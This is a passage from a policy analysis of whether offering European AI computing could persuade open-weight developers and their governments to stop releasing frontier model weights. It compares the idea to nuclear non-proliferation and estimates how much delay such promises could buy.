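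An agreement on model weights would also survive one state's defection less easily than the nuclear non-proliferation system has, because a single release would give the capability to everyone. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and then built nuclear weapons, it did not give them to every other government. The IAEA's expert group could still reasonably call the wider system successful in limiting the spread of weapons, though not in preventing it entirely.

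Model weights are easier to control than nuclear technology only in that violations are easier to detect. Iran worked on its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. A public release cannot stay secret, so a condition against releasing weights would need little of the inspection that the nuclear rules, or an "IAEA for AI", would require.

Promising not to release model weights is also a smaller concession than giving up enrichment. A country that gives up enrichment cannot make fuel even for itself, while a developer gives up only offering its weights for public download. No treaty gives developers an inalienable right to publish, either. Yet governments objected to the fuel proposals partly because the countries proposing them would keep their own enrichment plants. Developers of open models could make a similar complaint if the companies that designed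 the condition had always kept their best models closed and so gave up nothing.

Reactor fuel was a closer substitute for what states gave up than computing is for what developers would give up. Fuel gave customers what an enrichment plant would have produced, but time on a cluster does not give a developer the users and reputation that open release brings. Customers also stayed dependent on the supply, because a reactor needs refuelling every year or two for decades, while a developer needs the cluster only until its model is trained. Reactor fuel can serve as a starting point for bomb material, but the customer would still need an enrichment plant to use it that way, and a developer faces no such obstacle to releasing a model trained on shared computing.

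### Keeping the technology without passing it on

The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers a closer parallel to the release promise. Its members, 46 countries in 2011, coordinate their nuclear exports. Those with enrichment plants keep and use them, but since the 1970s the group has informally refrained from transferring the technology to countries outside the group. According to Nikitin and colleagues, the policy is voluntary and has resulted in no contractual transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to new states. When members have built plants for others, as Russia did in China, they have used a "black box" design, which lets the customer run the machines without being able to copy them. Similarly, a developer that serves a closed model through its own interface lets customers use the model without giving them its weights.

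Countries that sell enriched uranium withheld enrichment technology for decades without being paid to, which is encouraging. But they profit from having few competitors, so withholding it was in their interest. A developer that publishes its weights has usually decided that it gains more by doing so, and would need a reason to change its mind.

The group's export rules also did not stop theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. The IAEA's experts later praised Urenco for its oversight of technology and staff. Khan took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Each buyer still had to obtain thousands of precisely made parts and learn to run the centrifuges, which took years, and Libya never got a working plant.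 By contrast, someone who downloads a finished model needs only the computers to run it.

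## Which companies and states would accept?

The nuclear cases suggest that the developers most likely to accept are those that lack computing and publish weights mainly to achieve some other goal. In late 2026, hardly any developer of strong open models meets both conditions. The closest are Chinese companies, which a European facility would struggle to admit.

Eight companies are the most obvious candidates to release model weights, and five of them are Chinese. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model, on 10 September. Its download page lists an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell the model. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI the Kimi series, and Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, the GLM series. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* put Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion parameters and GLM-5.1 at 754 billion in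 April, and newer versions of both have followed. Xiaomi makes MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

The other three companies are Mistral, Meta (publisher of the Llama models) and Nvidia (publisher of the Nemotron series). Public projects such as EUROPA and state-backed institutes in the United Arab Emirates also belong on the list, although their models have so far been weaker. OpenAI and Google publish small open models but keep their best ones closed. They would give up almost nothing by accepting a release condition, so computing used to recruit them would mostly be wasted.

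| Potential releaser | Does it lack computing? | Could a gigafactory admit it? | How much does it depend on release? | Could its government sign for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Yes, especially modern American chips | Hardly, under present rules | Heavily abroad, less at home | Yes, but Beijing shows no wish to |
| Alibaba, Xiaomi | Somewhat; they have money but face the same chip limits | Hardly | Moderately; both have other businesses | As above |
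| Mistral | Somewhat | Yes | Heavily | In principle, through France or the EU |
| Meta | No | Yes, as a paying customer | Little | Washington opposes such controls |
| Nvidia | No | Yes, but it supplies the chips | Indirectly; open models sell chips | As above |
| European public projects | Yes | Yes | Their mission or funding usually demands it | Yes |
| Emirati institutes | Less than before | Commercial capacity only | Mainly for prestige | Yes, most easily of all |

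### The companies that need chips most

The Chinese start-ups have the most to gain. American export controls may already be delaying new models from Zhipu and Moonshot, and even a modest share of a European facility would provide a lot of computing compared with their published training runs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Training it took about 10^25 FLOP, or 6.7 million H100-hours, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

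The EU's first contracts might give each of four members 7 million hours a year, enough for a main training run of this size. DeepSeek would need more computing for its preliminary experiments and for the more than ten specialist models that it trains first and then uses to teach the final one.

However, DeepSeek has found ways to use less computing power. According to The Decoder, V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent of the operations that its predecessor needed to process a very long text. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* also reports that the V4 models run on Huawei's latest chips. This means DeepSeek can serve customers without American hardware, though it doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained the models on Huawei chips, which is harder. If Huawei's chips improve, an offer of Nvidia chips will be worth less.

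For Chinese companies, the main obstacle is being admitted. China is not on the list of countries whose companies may bid in the gigafactory call, and sites with American chips must follow American restrictions on how the chips are used. The United States also put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Beijing may object too. When shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled this spring, The Indian Express attributed the delay to disagreements on both sides over the terms of sale.

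The Americans who talk most about restraint are unlikely to support such an offer. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says he combined this with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. A facility that gave Chinese developers access to the chips that export controls deny them would undo part of Amodei's plan, even if it led them to release fewer model weights.

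Even if a facility could admit Chinese developers, it would have to make up for what they gain by releasing weights. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to many models, has fallen from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. Chinese models took much of the difference. Price explains part of this shift, and low prices don't require open weights. In April DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5.

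Foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China can have a Western company run an open Chinese model for them. A Chinese company that closed its model would lose most of these customers, however little it charged. It would lose fewer customers in China, where users have less reason to distrust a Chinese supplier. A shared computing facility might prevent some of the foreign losses by hosting the closed model in Europe, so that customers' data stayed there, though European ministries would probably still hesitate to use it.

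Alibaba and Xiaomi are in a different position from the start-ups. Alibaba has a large cloud business, and releasing models openly brings it customers who run them on its machines. In 2025 it published most of its Qwen3 models but made the largest, Qwen3-Max, available only through its own interface. A release condition with a high threshold would commit it to continuing that practice. Xiaomi earns its money from phones, cars and appliances, and could presumably stop publishing models without much harm to sales. Both companies can pay for computing, so only access to chips they can't otherwise buy would tempt them.

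Any offer to DeepSeek would also have to come soon. DeepSeek describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in a new family and says a larger one, V4.1 Pro, will follow. The gigafactories will open too late to influence that release, and probably the one after it.

### What Beijing might sign

The Chinese government could order all five companies to stop releasing the weights of models above a threshold, but it has little reason to do so in return for European computing. The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages grow. President Xi Jinping did not agree to a slowdown when he visited Washington in September.

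At the UN, China sounds more open to international rules than the United States does. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a global governance framework "at an early date". He also attacked Pax Silica, the American-led initiative whose members' companies qualify for the European gigafactories, as an exclusive circle that forces countries to choose sides. China may therefore already see the gigafactories as part of the arrangement it objects to.

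China could instead build its own shared facility. In July it backed the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Such a body could run a cluster of Chinese chips and give DeepSeek and Moonshot access without American permission. But China presents open models as something it offers other countries, and nothing suggests that it would use a facility to limit them.

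### Mistral, after the download

Mistral has none of these admission problems. It is European and qualifies for both the EU's own share of gigafactory time and commercial capacity. It also published the weights of Large 4 within the month it had promised, on 29 October, two days after the public release date that CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, had given in mid-October.

Mistral could use more chips. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), and its previous large model on 3,000 H200s, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. A yearly share of 7 million H100 hours equals about 800 H100s running all year. That would add about a fifth to the computing power used for Large 4 if those accelerators are as fast as H100s, or less than a tenth if they are B200s. All the public training time at the seven sites, equivalent to about 12,800 chips,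 would change what Mistral could attempt, but governments could hardly give it all to one company.

Mistral can also buy computing. news.at reports that it raised €3 billion in September, in a round led by Samsung that valued it at more than €21 billion. A yearly share worth $21 million is about 0.6 per cent of the amount raised. It's hard to see why the company would stop releasing weights, which is central to its marketing, for so little.

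Mistral may depend less on openness than its slogans suggest. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), which announced a smaller model in March, mentions "our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI". The Apache 2.0 licence for that model and Large 3 lets anyone offer them as a service. Large 4's licence does not, so Mistral has already begun to reserve some of the income from its best model for itself. According to news.at, it also provides a specialised version for security work only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense.

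A narrow condition might therefore suit Mistral. If it applied only to models that independent testers found dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, Mistral could keep publishing general models like Large 4 and sell restricted ones to vetted customers. Accepting the condition would be harder if testers placed a flagship model above the threshold, because Mistral sells European governments and banks the assurance that nobody can take their model away. It would have to replace the download with private copies under contract. The draft promise allows this as long as each recipient accepts the same restriction. Some large customers would probably agree, but start-ups and hobbyists would go elsewhere.

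French politics would make a full condition even harder to secure. After the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, President Emmanuel Macron said France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Mistral is the main French company such a policy would support. The French government is unlikely to press Mistral to stop releasing model weights when it has just seen a foreign supplier switch off a model.

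On 9 November, Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call for AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Mistral had published Large 4's weights eleven days earlier and can't shut down the copies that others hold. Either the promise covers only models that a company serves itself, or Mistral can't fully keep it for open models.

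### The real CERN makes an offer

CNA reports that Mistral also signed a statement of intent with CERN itself on 15 October for a long-term partnership, which is very different from the bargain named after the laboratory. They plan a "Large Physics Model" called Flare, trained on billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text. CERN now uses several tools for each step in turning detector data into a picture of a collision, and Flare would replace some of the algorithms that reconstruct and identify particles. Neither side has given a budget or a date.

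CERN mainly contributes data. It holds about an exabyte (a million terabytes) from the Large Hadron Collider, and expects ten times as many collisions after an upgrade around 2030. A company that wants to compete in science can't buy this data from a cloud provider. The deal therefore supports the idea that a public facility can attract a developer with data when its chips would not be enough.

But CERN asked for sharing in return. Enrica Porcari, its chief information officer, said the partnership would advance capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, used the occasion to criticise companies that keep their advantages to themselves. A model of particle collisions is little use to criminals, so a release condition would not apply to it. But the partners have said they may extend the work to other sciences. If they turn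 to biology, CERN's tradition of publishing could become a problem, and they would do well to settle whether to release such models while the statement of intent is still vague.

### Companies with chips of their own

Meta already plans single sites larger than all seven gigafactories combined, so a share of public time would make no difference to it. However, The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If that continued, Meta might want capacity abroad, which it would rent from the commercial share, where access doesn't depend on withholding model weights.

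Meta might stop publishing model weights for its own reasons. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Because Meta earns its money from advertising, it can change this policy either way without losing its main income. That makes it easy to persuade in principle, but an offer of computing would not persuade it. Liability for harm, or the risk of it, would probably weigh more.

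Nvidia is the hardest to persuade. Everyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it, so Nvidia benefits from open models no matter who makes them. Its own open models also help keep developers on its hardware. Access to the facility would be a weak incentive, because the facility would be buying its machines from Nvidia. A large public buyer could instead try to use its purchases as leverage and ask Nvidia not to publish models above the threshold, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same machines to someone else.

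Both companies' leaders have also resisted the wider call for restraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly endorsed Amodei's appeal, while Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. The Brussels Times calls the division "commercial as much as philosophical". Most of the supporters sell access to closed models, and a rule against publishing weights would weaken their cheapest competitors. Developers of open models will therefore want someone other than their rivals to design the rule, though the supporters' commercial interest doesn't make it wrong.

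The US government will not sign for either company under its present policy. Donald Trump told the UN in September that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. The Irish Times reported that, when asked about working with China on the risks, he said he would rather not "because we're leading by a lot". He did agree to a hotline for reporting serious incidents. An American company could still accept a release condition by contract if the administration did not object.

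### Institutes that answer to a state

Public projects would be easier to bind, since the state that pays for them can set their terms. In Europe, those terms have so far favoured release. EUROPA must publish its model, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus published theirs on principle. The EU could change the rules of its next competition without persuading any company, but this would prevent the release only of models that the EU had paid for.

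The United Arab Emirates may be the state most likely to accept. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes the K2 models. Both institutions depend on the government, which could sign the agreement as the developer, and neither needs income from downloads. The country has also made a similar bargain before. In 2009 it gave up uranium enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation, on terms that protected it if a neighbour later got a better deal.

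The United Arab Emirates needs computing less than it once did. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If each performs at least as well as a B200, that is about 79,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what public buyers will control at all seven gigafactories combined in the first phase. The US government, which controls exports of those chips, is better placed than Europe to ask for something in return. The Emirates might agree, but its recent open models are small, so a promise not to release weights would protect against a release that is years away.

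### The leaders who signed in September

Most governments have no developer that could publish a frontier model, but many still want a say in how others handle the risk. Some of them signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. It has 22 signatories, with two from Finland, one from each of 19 other countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

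The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should have their models tested before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
3. UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold.

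Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and does not define its thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that Japan and India did not either. So none of the eight companies' home governments signed, though the Commission has some authority over Mistral. The appeal also does not mention model weights, so a government could sign it and keep funding open models, as the Commission does.

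Still, the second request shows what these governments might accept in exchange for a promise. They ask for expertise and evaluation, which cost much less than frontier training and don't teach anyone to build a dangerous model. A facility could train a country's testers, lend them machines and let them examine closed models under supervision. Singapore, which already has an AI safety institute, could help run such a programme. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave cross-border risk as his reason for signing and said supporters must "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

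Governments without a frontier developer may want access to strong closed models even more than shared computing, because few of their engineers could use the chips. Access to these models would also replace what the governments lose if open models fall behind. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that, after Washington's decision in June, the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models for cyber defence. But access can stop at any moment, as it did in June, so a promise not to release weights in return would need firmer guarantees than the American companies have been able to give.

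A promise from Kenya or Iceland removes almost no risk today, because neither has anyone ready to publish such a model, but it could matter later. If France or China restricted release, a developer that wanted to escape the rule would look for a country with electricity, data centres and a tolerant government. It would have fewer options if many countries had already promised not to host such releases. The promise is also easiest to obtain before a country has an industry to protect, as the Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium suggests.

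In November, Macron gathered about 50 participants by video for talks that produced the Paris Call. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names six states that signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part in the talks, but neither Britain nor Japan is among the six. According to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. The declaration does not propose restricting open release, but a release condition can't work without agreed tests, and Mistral and the French government have now both promised to help develop them.

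### Eight developers at 90 per cent

Even if every developer were very willing to hold back, at least one would probably publish its weights. Suppose each of the eight companies is 90 per cent likely to keep its weights private above the threshold, and each decides independently. The chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each company would have to be almost 99 per cent likely to keep its weights private.

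All eight now publish weights, so 90 per cent is generous. The result also depends on whether they really decide independently.

| Assumption | Chance that all eight hold back |
|---|---|
| Each is 90% likely to, independently | 43% |
| Beijing makes one decision for all five Chinese companies, and everyone is 90% likely to hold back | 66% |
| The five Chinese companies are each 90% likely to, and Mistral, Meta and Nvidia 50% | 7% |
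| Each is 98.7% likely to, independently | 90% |

The second row shows the advantage of having a government sign. There is one chance of failure instead of five separate ones, even though the government is no more reliable than each company was. The disadvantage is that if Beijing decides against restraint, all five companies may publish their model weights.

The companies' choices would also affect one another. A developer gains more from publishing its weights when its rivals withhold theirs, but one that expects a rival to publish anyway may see no point in waiting. Both effects make it harder to keep every developer from publishing than the calculation implies. Under the draft promise, one release also frees every member to publish a model of the same strength.

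### What a delay is worth

Complete restraint is too strict a standard, because a later release can still be better than an earlier one. If the eight companies would reach a dangerous capability one month apart, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the first release comes on average about five months later than it otherwise would, counting complete restraint as a delay of eight months. If each company has only a 50 per cent chance of holding back, the average delay is one month. If the companies would reach the capability a week apart instead, the delays shrink to about five weeks and one week.

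Which company reaches the threshold first matters more than how many accept. If that company refuses, there is no delay, even if the other seven accept. A funder with limited computing should therefore concentrate on the company likely to get there first, which in 2026 is probably a Chinese one. According to news.at, Mistral itself concedes that Chinese open models rank above its Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's independent index.

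The leading open models are also close in capability. On Mistral's test of software vulnerabilities, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57 per cent and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56, so if DeepSeek had withheld its model, the best one available to attackers would have scored only one point lower. If all five Chinese companies had withheld theirs, the best open score in that comparison might have been Large 4's 51. Six points probably don't represent many months of progress, though the exact number is unknown.

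Any delay would add to the existing gap between open and closed models. In April, DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, more recently estimated the gap at four to seven months for cyber capability. An extra five months would roughly double that gap, giving defenders nine to twelve months between the first closed model with a given skill and the first open one.

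Defenders can use those months only if they have access to the closed model. In June, American companies could not use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in their own software because Washington's order had led Anthropic to take it offline altogether. The order would have kept a European hospital from using the model even if it had stayed online. A release condition would give such a hospital more time but no better tools, unless the facility also provided access to the models that its members withheld. The members should be willing to allow this, since they would be paid.

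The value of a delay also depends on the danger. Software companies can often repair a known flaw in days, and most of their customers install the repair within months, so a five-month delay would prevent real harm. Vaccines, air filtration and better screening of synthetic DNA take years to put in place. Five months would therefore achieve little against a model that helped people make pathogens, and the facility would need nearly every capable developer to withhold its weights for much longer.
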